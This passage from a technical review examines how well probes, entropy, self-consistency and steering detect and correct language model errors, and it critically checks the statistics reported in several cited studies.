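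The table is therefore weak evidence that the probe adds nothing on Llama or Ministral. The gains on Qwen and Gemma suggest it adds something there, but the test sets are small, and the bootstrap standard deviations of the individual AUROCs are mostly between 0.02 and 0.06. Gemma's gain of 0.088 on MedicalQA depends on only about 26 right answers. The paper gives no paired interval for any of the gains.

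Adding the probe gave a larger improvement over the averaged log-probability, which needs no extra samples. Combining the two gave a higher AUROC than the log-probability alone in 10 of 12 cases, with an average gain of 0.088. But the combination was only 0.004 better than the probe alone, so nearly all of the gain came from the probe. This comparison equalises compute per question but not supervision, because the log-probability used no labels.

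The data split is mostly sound. The researchers chose the probe's layer by cross-validation within the training set and chose their thresholds using a separate calibration set of about 150 answers. They don't describe any human check of the judge model that graded the answers.

This study also measures abstention, where the results differ from those for AUROC. On BioASQ with Ministral, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved excess AURC from 0.132 to 0.114. With the combination, selective risk could fall below 15% while the model still answered a useful share of questions, which was not possible with semantic entropy alone. A team that needed a low error rate would choose the combination despite its lower AUROC. Across all 12 cases, adding the probe improved excess AURC in seven and target calibration error in five.

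### Answers given with near-certainty

*The Alignment Paradox* looks only at answers whose geometric mean token probability is at least 0.95. It compares five base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. On 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, the post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many errors at this level of confidence, with Qwen3-8B's errors rising from 50 to 1,768.

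The researchers took 500 confident errors and 500 confident right answers from each of two post-trained models to find out which measures can still detect such errors. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, is another measure of ranking quality.

| Score | Mistral AUROC | Mistral AUPR | Qwen AUROC | Qwen AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.676 | 0.732 | 0.710 |
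| Answer confidence | 0.661 | 0.641 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Gap between the two highest token scores | 0.609 | 0.591 | 0.697 | 0.652 |
| Layer at which the model settles on its token | 0.608 | 0.665 | 0.499 | 0.781 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.535 | 0.981 | 0.516 | 1.000 |

Final-layer entropy, which the paper calls the strongest probe, involves no training, so it isn't a probe in the usual sense. The last layer's distribution over tokens is the model's output distribution, and the paper's layer analysis uses the distribution at the first generated position. Final-layer entropy therefore seems to be the same as first-token entropy. Its lead over answer confidence is small (0.025 on Mistral and 0.009 on Qwen), and the paper gives no interval for either gap.

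The self-consistency row has an AUPR of 1 and an AUROC of 0.516, which can't both be right. Recall is the share of wrong answers that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong. An AUPR of 1 means that precision stays at 1 until the detector has flagged every wrong answer. The detector must therefore score every wrong answer above every right one, which would make the AUROC 1 too.

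Another column has the same problem. It gives the share of right answers that a detector flags by the time it has flagged 95% of the wrong ones. For self-consistency, this is 0% on Qwen and 8.2% on Mistral. Those figures alone imply an AUROC of at least 0.95 on Qwen and at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.082) = 0.87 on Mistral. The AUROC column and the other two columns therefore can't describe the same scores on the same answers.

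The paper doesn't explain the mismatch. The same AUROCs, 0.535 and 0.516, appear in another of its tables, whose caption describes a sample of 1,000 confident errors and no right answers. Every flagged answer in such a sample is wrong, so any score would have an AUPR of 1, which would explain Qwen's AUPR. But the AUROCs and the 8.2% for Mistral both require right answers as well as wrong ones, so this can't be the whole explanation.

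Ties probably explain the AUPR of 0.781 in the row above, where the AUROC is only 0.499. Qwen nearly always settles on its token in the last layer or two, so most answers have almost the same score. If every score were tied and half the answers were wrong, the precision-recall curve would have two points, with precision 1 at zero recall (by convention) and precision 0.5 at full recall. The area under a straight line between them is 0.75, even though the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Ties can't produce an AUPR of 1.000 when half the answers are wrong, so they don't explain the self-consistency row.

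The AUROCs near 0.5 are more plausible than the AUPRs, because semantic entropy also scored only 0.51 on post-trained models in the main text. Even so, the choice of errors may have made sampling look worse than it is. When the researchers resampled the confident errors, 68% were stable, meaning the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Their analysis of the layers used only errors that had passed such a check, and it's unclear from the detection table whether its 500 errors had too. If they had, the test left out the errors that self-consistency is best at catching. If self-consistency had ranked that missing 32% correctly 90% of the time, Mistral's AUROC over all confident errors would have been 0.68 × 0.535 + 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.65.

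Grading is a smaller concern. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed 493. They didn't audit the answers graded correct, and the grader accepts any answer that contains an accepted name, so it may have marked some wrong answers correct.

The paper also measures abstention on all the confident answers, which are a better guide to deployment than a sample in which half the answers are wrong. Withholding the 20% of answers with the highest final-layer entropy raised accuracy by 3.1 points to 77.7% on Mistral and by 5.5 points to 79.3% on Qwen. A perfect detector would have reached about 93% on Mistral and 92% on Qwen. Withholding the same share of answers by answer confidence gave exactly the same accuracies, so entropy's higher AUROC made no difference at this coverage.

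The 80% coverage applies only to answers that had already passed the 0.95 cut. Mistral gave 5,537 such answers across 22,267 questions, so at 80% coverage the system would answer about 20% of all questions, and 22% of those answers would be wrong. The AURC figures in the same table seem to come from different data. Random rejection should have an AURC equal to the error rate, which is 0.254 for Mistral, but the table lists 0.508. A value near 0.5 fits the sample of 500 errors and 500 right answers.

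Results in an appendix suggest that a trained probe could do better. For Mistral before extra preference training, linear probes separated 2,000 confident errors from 2,000 confident right answers with an AUROC of up to 0.809. Final-layer entropy reached 0.686 in the main comparison, but on a different sample. It is also unclear where the 2,000 errors came from. The paper's counts of confident errors for the post-trained Mistral range from 1,366 to 1,630, so the 2,000 can't all be that model's own errors on these questions.

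The probes may also have learned to recognise which dataset a question came from. By one of the paper's counts, PopQA supplied 72% of Mistral's confident errors but only 50% of its confident right answers. A rule that flagged every PopQA answer would have an AUROC of ½ + ½ × (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.61. To show how much of the 0.809 comes from the model's internal state, one could train a question-only classifier on the same answers and compute entropy for them.

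### The claim each study establishes

| Study | Beats chance | Beats a baseline | Adds to a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Yes for the probe on the larger models | No. Confidence beats the probe, convincingly on the two largest models | Not tested |
| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Yes for the disagreement score on most models | Yes against confidence and self-consistency, on a synthetic task and with unequal supervision. Unresolved against entropy | Not tested |
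| Phillips and colleagues | Yes for the probe in most cases | Usually against the averaged log-probability. Against semantic entropy, it depends on the model | Suggestive for Qwen and Gemma. Unresolved for Llama and Ministral because of how they fitted the combination |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Yes for final-layer entropy. Doubtful for self-consistency | Entropy beats self-consistency on confident errors, if the printed AUROCs are right. Its lead over answer confidence is unresolved | Not tested |

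## Why an error is easier to flag than to correct

At 80% coverage, the team's probe withholds 200 of the 1,000 answers, 120 of them wrong and 80 right. Users then get no answer to those questions, so the team may want to replace the flagged answers instead. How well replacement works depends first on how many other answers are possible.

### What a flag leaves open

If every question had a yes-or-no answer, the system could correct a wrong answer by switching it. Switching all 200 flagged answers would correct the 120 wrong ones and make the 80 right ones wrong, so accuracy would rise from 70% to 74%. Switching raises accuracy whenever more than half of the flagged answers are wrong.

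With *K* options, a flag rules out one and leaves *K* − 1. If the system picks one of those at random, the same 200 flags give these results:

| Options | Repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 80 | +40 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | −40 |
| 5 | 30 | 80 | −50 |

The model's second choice is usually a better guess than a random option. But it would have to be right for more than two-thirds of the 120 wrong answers to outweigh the 80 correct answers lost by switching.

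Free-text questions have no list of options, so if a model gives the wrong birthplace for a novelist, flagging the answer doesn't indicate which town is right. Some detectors do supply a candidate answer. The probe of Ravulapalli and colleagues predicts its own answer, and comparing models provides the other models' answers. These methods act as second solvers, so their corrections are only as accurate as the second solver is on the flagged questions.

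Sometimes a method flags an error, but all the candidate answers are wrong. In an example from *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026), a Llama 2 model had to calculate a woman's income from selling eggs. Its arithmetic was correct but its plan was wrong, and it answered $82 instead of $18. Hegde's method turned the model's calculations into a small program, changed the price of an egg from $2 to $5, and compared the program's result with the model's answer to the changed question. The program gave $205 and the model gave $450. The mismatch correctly flagged the original answer, but neither number helps to correct it, because the right answer to the changed question is $45.

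### Counting repairs and breaks

A correction step can be a switch, a second attempt or a prompt to reconsider. In each case,

net gain = flagged wrong answers × repair rate − flagged right answers × break rate

The repair rate is the share of flagged wrong answers that become right, and the break rate is the share of flagged right answers that become wrong. For the team, with 120 wrong answers and 80 right answers flagged, the net gain in right answers is 120 × repair rate − 80 × break rate. This is positive if the repair rate is more than two-thirds of the break rate.

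If the team generates new answers to the 200 flagged questions, with a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 10%, it repairs 36 answers and breaks 8.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every answer | 700 | 300 | 0 |
| Withhold the 200 | 620 | 180 | 200 |
| Regenerate the 200 | 728 | 272 | 0 |

Regenerating is better than keeping every answer, but it isn't clearly better than abstaining. It gives users 108 more right answers than abstaining does, but also 92 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, at least three-quarters of the regenerated answers would have to be right for regenerating to be worthwhile. To reach that share, regenerating would have to correct at least 58% of the wrong answers it replaces, even if it never made any right answers wrong.

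Hegde writes the break-even condition in terms of the detector. A retry is worthwhile only if the share of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds

break rate / (repair rate + break rate)

Hegde's detector flagged 540 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems, and 87.6% of those answers (about 473) were wrong. Retries repaired only 12.3% of wrong answers, and at that rate they would fix about 58 of the 473. Even if all 540 flagged answers had been wrong, retries would fix only about 66. None of the retry policies Hegde tested improved accuracy significantly. The model solved only 28% of the problems at the first attempt, so stronger models may have a much higher repair rate.

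### A lower bound on generated errors

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a relation between generating errors and failing to recognise them. They divide the plausible responses to a prompt into valid and erroneous ones. They then imagine a test in which half the examples are valid responses from the training distribution and half are erroneous responses drawn at random. The model classifies a response as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of erroneous responses. If it misclassifies a share *m* of the examples, then

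rate of generated errors ≥ 2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model generates the responses it gives a probability above 1/*E* and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. With several prompts, *V* is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and *E* is the smallest number of erroneous ones.

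For a single prompt, the proof is short:

1. Because the test is half valid and half erroneous, 2*m* is the sum of two shares: the share of erroneous responses above the threshold, and the share of the training distribution at or below it.
2. Each erroneous response above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/*E*. The model therefore generates such responses at least as often as the first share.
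3. The second share exceeds the rate at which the model generates responses at or below the threshold by at most δ.
4. The valid responses at or below the threshold have a total probability of at most *V*/*E*, since each has at most 1/*E*. Everything else that the model generates there is an error.
5. Adding steps 2 to 4 shows that 2*m* is at most the rate of generated errors plus *V*/*E* plus δ.

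For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is 0.005. If *m* is 0.2 and δ is 0.01, the model generates an error at least 38% of the time.

The theorem assumes error-free training data, but Kalai and colleagues expect real, noisy data to raise error rates. The bound is useful only if wrong responses greatly outnumber valid ones and δ is small. They argue that δ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would reduce its training loss, but later training can make δ large. The bound does not make errors inevitable, because a system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise responds "I don't know" makes no errors.

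For multiple-choice questions with *C* options and no way to abstain, a similar bound has no δ:

rate of generated errors ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × *m**

where *m** is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family can reach with any threshold. The multiplier is 1.5 for four options and exactly 1 for two, so the extra factor disappears in the case where a flag is also a correction.

These bounds apply to answers that a model generates from scratch, not to second attempts, so they don't imply anything about repair or break rates. The classification task also differs from failure detection because its erroneous examples are random. A failure detector has to recognise the model's own wrong answers, to which the model often assigned high probability. Poor recognition implies many generated errors, but when *m* is near zero the bound is too, so it doesn't show whether the model can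 produce a right answer.

With a good detector, a system can correct some errors by sampling until the detector accepts an answer, but this works only if the model sometimes generates the right one.

### Errors that another attempt can fix

A wrong answer can have at least three causes. The model may lack the knowledge, fail to use knowledge it has, or draw an unlucky sample.

Errors caused by missing knowledge are the hardest to correct. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts. Self-consistency would easily flag this error because the answers disagree, but for the same reason, sampling more dates would be very unlikely to settle on the right one.

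Errors caused by unlucky sampling are much easier to correct. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a new sample has a 70% chance of correcting a wrong answer and a 30% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so resampling every question leaves average accuracy unchanged. Accuracy improves when mainly the wrong answers are resampled.

*A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) gives examples of the remaining cause. The study interrupted two reasoning models every 256 tokens and made them answer at once. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from each model, the last boxed result in the model's reasoning was already right in 6 cases for Qwen3 and 24 for DeepSeek. To fix those errors, the system needs to read out that result, not reason for longer. The sample included only one wrong answer per problem, so these shares may not hold for all errors.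 When an answer changed from wrong to right, it stayed right at the next four checks about 82% to 83% of the time, so a repair rate measured immediately after a change can be too high.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* estimates how common recoverable errors are. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, attempted 35,854 hard maths problems, usually four times each. For every wrong attempt, the researchers went back to points along the reasoning, including the start, and generated 8 or 16 continuations from each. They then sorted the failures by how many continuations reached the right answer.

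| Continuations that succeeded | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than 10% | 56% | 53% |
| More than 10% at first or later on, but not after a certain step | 39% | 38% |
| Still more than 10% at the last point checked | 5% | 9% |

More than half of the failures are in the first row, where further attempts rarely succeed. In the second row, going back to an earlier step could help. In the third, the model could still have reached the right answer from where it ended up.

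The value in the first row is probably too large, because the researchers limited each continuation to 4,096 tokens but allowed the original attempts about 16,000. A continuation from the start could run out of tokens on a problem that the model can solve. The results cover only one model family and only mathematics.

The study's main probe detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81, but it flagged some kinds of failure more often than others. On the 8B model, with the threshold set at a predicted 50% chance of being right, it flagged 53% of the failures in the third row and about 20% of the others. Third-row failures make up 9% of all errors but 21% of the flagged ones, so a retry should repair a larger share of flagged errors than of all errors. Another probe, which used the same activations but was trained differently, ranked the failures in the second and third rows in the opposite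 order. Two detectors with similar AUROCs can therefore lead to different repair rates.

The team could try to predict which remedy will work. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) does this with statistics from several failed attempts, without reading their text. On problems where retries were not enough but another intervention could help, choosing the intervention this way raised the rescue rate by 12.2%. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) sorted 2,225 failed runs of AI agents into eight causes, including faulty reasoning, missing facts and tool errors, and found that the cause gave only partial information about which change to the agent would help.

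Models can also recover from an error without visibly detecting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning on grade-school maths problems. The R1 models tested left the error in place but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B explicitly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and recovered without an explicit correction in another 20.1%. A detector that flags any answer with a mistake in its reasoning would flag many right answers from these models, and a retry could replace them with wrong ones.

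### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest correction method is to ask the model to review its answer and try again. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with up to two rounds of review. A second version of the test used the correct labels to stop reviewing as soon as an answer was right. The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K (maths), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA (facts).

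| Model and dataset | First answer | After two rounds | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The labels act as a perfect detector because they prevent the models from changing any right answer. Without them, two rounds of review lowered accuracy in all six cases. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not properly judge their own reasoning.

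The gains with labels partly reflect the number of options. GPT-3.5 repaired 57% of its errors on CommonSenseQA, but the questions have five options, so two random guesses among the remaining four would repair 50%. GPT-4 repaired only 19%, perhaps because it tended to keep its first answer.

Huang and colleagues also found that some earlier gains came from a weak first prompt. In a writing task with required content, a published self-correction method had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8 without correction, and adding the correction step lowered this to 75.1. Extra computation can also explain apparent gains. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, a majority vote reached 88.2%, compared with 83.0% for a debate between copies of the model.

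Newer models do better on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. One task was SAT, which requires finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solutions can be hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. Another was the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives repairs and breaks as percentages of all questions.

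| Model | SAT: repaired, broken | BBEH: repaired, broken |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5, 2.1 | 8.5, 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9, 0 | 12.8, 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5, 0.4 | 7.0, 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6, 0.4 | 15.5, 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0, 0 | 4.0, 2.9 |

On SAT, the second pass corrected about half of Mistral's errors and more than half of every other model's, and it changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones. On BBEH, it changed about as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right for three of the models, and only DeepSeek and Flash Lite improved significantly. A model can check a proposed SAT solution against the formula, but it often has no such check for a multiple-choice answer.

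The number of alternatives doesn't fully explain these results. All five models improved significantly on the open-ended part of BBEH, with accuracy rising 1 to 12 points, even though open questions have more possible answers. The two parts contain different tasks, and Stav and colleagues note that many BBEH answers can be checked against explicit criteria. Across BBEH's subtasks, the average gain correlated at 0.65 with how easy the answers were to verify, as rated by two other language models.

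A net gain can also come from little more than guessing again. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Haiku first got 11% right. The second pass changed 77% of those right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of the wrong ones. Accuracy still rose to 13.5% because so many of the first answers were wrong, though the rise was not significant. Stav and colleagues did not compare self-correction with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so some of their larger gains may also come from the extra computation.

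Outside feedback can help a system flag errors or correct them. A failed unit test flags a faulty program and may also show which input caused the failure, while a passed test gives the system a reason to keep a correct program. Retrieval can supply a fact that the model never learned, which resampling can't do. Unit tests and retrieval are both less reliable than the correct labels in Huang and colleagues' experiments, since tests can miss bugs and a search can return the wrong document. The team should therefore measure repair and break rates with the tests or documents it will use.

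### When finding the error is harder

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues argue in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) that models' main difficulty is finding errors. They collected step-by-step solutions to five kinds of reasoning problem and had people or a program mark the first mistake in each, if there was one. GPT-4, the best model they tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

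In a separate test of correction, a PaLM 2 model received the true location of the first mistake in its own solution. The model replaced that step with a different one and then completed the solution. In a comparison condition, it received a random location instead.

| Task | Average steps | True location: wrong answers repaired, right answers broken | Random location: repaired, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
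| Sorting words | 11.7 | 24%, 11% | 12%, 16% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 5.4 | 44%, 7% | 20%, 7% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 37%, 11% | 22%, 13% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 18%, 0% | 11%, 9% |
| Matching brackets | 24.5 | 18%, 7% | 5%, 16% |

Knowing an error's location clearly helps, but on every task the model still failed to repair more than half of its wrong answers. The correction method was deliberately simple, and a better one might repair more. The break rates are rough, because four of the tasks had only 45 right answers each and the fifth had 88.

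The value of the retry depends on how accurate the model already is. For tracking shuffled objects, Tyen and colleagues calculate that the retry would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. At the same rates, the retry lowers accuracy if the model starts above about 87%.

Much of the apparent conflict with other studies arises because they mean different things by "finding" an error. Flagging an answer has two possible outcomes, while locating a mistake in a ten-step solution has eleven, including "no mistake". Tyen and colleagues also tested whether models could identify wrong final answers. On four of the five tasks, GPT-4 prompted to check each step did better than a rule that calls every answer wrong, though sometimes by very little. Flagging wrong answers was therefore feasible to some extent even where attempts to locate the exact mistake often failed.

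*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) later confirmed that locating mistakes is difficult. Six models struggled to find the error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct one. Most could use the correct solution to rewrite the student's work properly, though Qwen2.5-72B-Math was significantly worse at this, with 69.6% correct, and was also weaker at locating errors. Correction was easier than location in this test mainly because the models already had a correct solution to adapt.

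Probes also have trouble locating errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* trained a probe to find the step after which the 4B model could no longer recover. The probe came within two steps of the target in 46.3% of cases, compared with 46.9% for a rule that used only the length of the reasoning. It did not beat the rule in any of the ten training runs. Averaging five probes gave a small gain under one of two training settings, so the activations may contain some information about the location. The target steps were estimated from small numbers of continuations, which makes the labels noisy, and nobody knows how well a perfect method would score against them.

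The system doesn't need to locate an error exactly if it can start again. A better way to find the bottleneck is to calculate how much the system would gain from improving detection and from improving repair. The table assumes a repair rate of 30% and a break rate of 10%. A perfect detector would flag every wrong answer and no right ones. A perfect repair step would fix every flagged wrong answer but still break 10% of the flagged right ones. The second model is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions, and the probe flags the same shares of wrong and right answers as before.

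| Wrong answers in 1,000 | Flagged: wrong, right | Current net gain | With a perfect detector | With a perfect repair step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 120, 80 | +28 | +90 | +112 |
| 40 | 16, 110 | −6 | +12 | +5 |

Repair limits the team's model more than detection does, but detection is the greater limit for the more accurate model because most of its flagged answers are right. In Hegde's experiment, repair is clearly harder than detection. Flagging all 952 wrong answers would lead to about 117 repairs, whereas fixing all 473 wrong answers already flagged would produce a net gain of at least 406 right answers, even if every flagged right answer became wrong.

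## Experiments that tried to correct flagged errors

The team's probe is a direction in activation space, and wrong answers tend to lie further along it than right ones. The same direction could be used to correct errors by pushing the activations the opposite way while the model runs, which is called steering. Studies that have tried this report results ranging from no errors corrected to a model's accuracy more than doubling.

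### How steering works

A typical experiment has five steps:

1. Run the model on graded questions and save the activations at one layer and one token position.
2. Average the activations over the right answers and over the wrong ones, and subtract to get a direction *v* = mean(right) − mean(wrong).
3. On a new question, when the model reaches that layer, replace the activation *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.
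4. Let the later layers and the rest of the answer run as usual.
5. Grade the new answers and count the repairs and breaks.

Some studies use the probe's weight vector in place of *v*. Both methods leave the model's weights unchanged and need only the labels used to train the detector.

### Why a direction that predicts errors may not cause them

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. The first measures how obscure the subject of the question is, and later layers use the second to determine which town the model names as a novelist's birthplace. The model is wrong more often about obscure people, so the first number averages 3 for wrong answers and 1 for right ones. The second averages 0 in both groups. The direction *v* is then (−2, 0). Adding *v* lowers the first number, so a probe would classify an obscure novelist as famous. The second number doesn't change, and the model still names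 the same wrong town.

Even a direction that affects the answer may not correct it, because the vector *v* is the same for every question and can't specify the right town for each novelist. At best, it could change how the model answers in general, for example by making it more cautious.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found separate directions for predicting and for steering. From layer 5 onwards, a linear detector separated real names from made-up ones with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along its direction made the model invent more facts about the made-up ones. A different direction, associated with refusing to answer, was a weak detector but did change the model's behaviour. In four models, the cosine between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20 (an angle of 78° to 83°). Rotating the detection direction 15° towards the other one raised one kind of refusal from 13% to 60%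 in a held-out test. However, a refusal only withholds an answer, which a system with a perfect detector could do without steering.

In two studies of written reasoning, probes detected errors, but intervening on what they detected did little or nothing to correct them. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe detected wrong reasoning with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier that used only the words. Subtracting the probe's direction improved accuracy by at most 4%, and a strong intervention lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 6%. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe flagged 96% to 100% of reasoning traces that contained an error. One intervention reduced the flagged share to between 32% and 39% without increasing the number of correct answers, so what the probe detected was probably not the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

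### No repairs in 42 combinations

Roy and colleagues steered the seven models on which they had compared probes with answer confidence. They added the difference between the class means at the last prompt token, in the layer where the probe worked best, at six strengths from −3 to +3 standard deviations. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a wrong answer, and neither did steering at the final layer.

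On the 500 TriviaQA questions, the seven models gave a total of about 2,550 wrong answers. If the researchers steered each of these at six strengths, they made about 15,000 repair attempts. Exactly zero repairs is a surprising result, because random perturbations repaired some errors in the two studies described below.

The lack of repairs is even harder to explain when the model samples its answers. Roy and colleagues repeated the steering at a temperature of 0.7 and still report no repairs. But sampling alone should turn some wrong answers into right ones. If it did so for only one in 200, a single pass through the 2,550 wrong answers would repair about 13.

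One possible explanation is that the steering never reached the output. Reading and steering activations both usually rely on hooks, pieces of code that run when the model reaches a given layer. Roy and colleagues mention a loading option that made hooks fail without an error message, and a bug that would have returned all zeros for Pythia-6.9B. They avoided both problems when they read the activations, but they don't report checking whether the steering had the same problems. They also don't report how many answers changed, how many right answers became wrong, or what effect steering in a random direction had.

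Two simple checks would show whether the steering was working. With a strength of zero, every answer should stay the same, and with a very large strength, the text should become garbled. Until someone runs these checks, the result is weak evidence about what causes errors. Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may merely correlate with errors, or that steering at one layer and one position may have been the wrong kind of intervention. They acknowledge that they can't tell which explanation is right.

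### Four methods on 400 triage cases

Basu and colleagues tried to make models catch medical hazards that the models had missed. The models read 400 patient messages, 144 of them hazardous, and wrote free-text advice. A program counted a hazard as caught if the advice contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

They tested four methods:

- **Concept steering** used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. The researchers set 20 hazard-related concepts to fixed values.
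- **Feature steering** used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, most of them inactive. They fixed 20 hazard-related features in Qwen2.5-7B.
- **Activation patching** added the average difference between caught and missed hazards at layer 22 of Qwen.
- **Truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering** added the same kind of difference at layer 23.

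| Method and setting | Missed hazards repaired | Caught hazards broken | Random control: repaired, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering, concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
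| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

The concept-steering results look much like the results of asking the model again without steering. Steerling caught 47 of the 132 hazards in this test, or 36%. If it answered every case again with a 36% chance of catching each hazard, regardless of its first answer, it would catch about 30 of the 85 hazards it had missed and miss about 30 of the 47 it had caught. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and lost 29 catches. The average concept's activation is only 0.0001, so setting it to zero hardly changes the computation. The baseline answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, and the steered answers apparently were too, so random sampling probably accounts for most of these changes.

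As in the study by Roy and colleagues, the feature steering code may not have altered the model's computation at all. Steering the hazard features changed no outputs, and neither did steering random ones. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they also passed the activations through the autoencoder, whose reconstruction is never exact, and that alone would normally change some answers.

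TSV steering at strength 10 had the best result, with 19 repairs and 4 breaks. If repairs and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation even after allowing for the five strengths tried. The random control at strength 10 ran out of computing time. At strength 5, a random direction repaired 3 hazards and broke 9, while the TSV had a net gain of 10, so the direction seems to matter. The TSV's net gain was still rising at the largest strength, so stronger steering might have repaired more.

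Even so, the net gain of 15 may overstate the benefit, because the researchers don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. A vector that made the model recommend a doctor to everyone would repair all 79 missed hazards and break none of the 65 caught ones, but it would also raise a false alarm for every benign case. Qwen had correctly raised no alarm on 216 of the benign cases, and if steering caused false alarms on 7% of those, the roughly 15 new errors would cancel the net gain. The paper also describes no held-out cases for this step, so the researchers seem to have computed the vector from the same hazards they tested it on.

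### The 53-point gap and the text parser

Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its actions. They subtracted Qwen's sensitivity, the share of hazards it caught (45.1%), from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). These are different quantities, since a detector with an AUROC of 98.2% can have any sensitivity from 0% to 100%, depending on its threshold.

Computing an AUROC for Qwen's own verdicts allows a direct comparison with the probe. Qwen flagged 65 of the 144 hazards and 40 of the 256 benign cases, so its AUROC is ½ + ½ × (0.451 − 0.156) = 0.65. The gap between the probe and Qwen's verdicts is 33 points, part of which may come from the probe recognising which cases physicians wrote.

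Much of the remaining gap comes from the program that searched for phrases. It counted "call your doctor" as catching a hazard but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which means much the same. With a better parser and no change to the model, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729. The number of hazards it caught rose from 65 to 105, leaving 39 missed. The 40 hazards recovered this way are more than twice as many as the best steering repaired.

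Basu and colleagues argue that the parser doesn't bias the steering results because they used the same one before and after steering. But in about half of the "missed" hazards used to build the steering direction, the model had given the right advice in words the parser didn't recognise. The direction could therefore partly encode wording, and in some of the 19 repairs the model may have given the same advice in a phrase the parser did recognise. Regrading the steered answers with the better parser would show how many.

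### Steering towards a different answer on each trial

Ravulapalli and colleagues had much better results on their synthetic task, in which the prompt pairs nouns with action words and then asks about one noun. Their probe predicts the right word, so it can provide a separate target for each trial. They steer as follows:

1. In the training trials, average the activations for each action word to get a mean μ for that word.
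2. On a test trial, compare the model's word with the probe's. If they agree, do nothing.
3. If they disagree, take the direction from the mean for the model's word to the mean for the probe's word.
4. Add a vector in that direction, half as long as the activation itself, at the last token of the question, and run the remaining layers.

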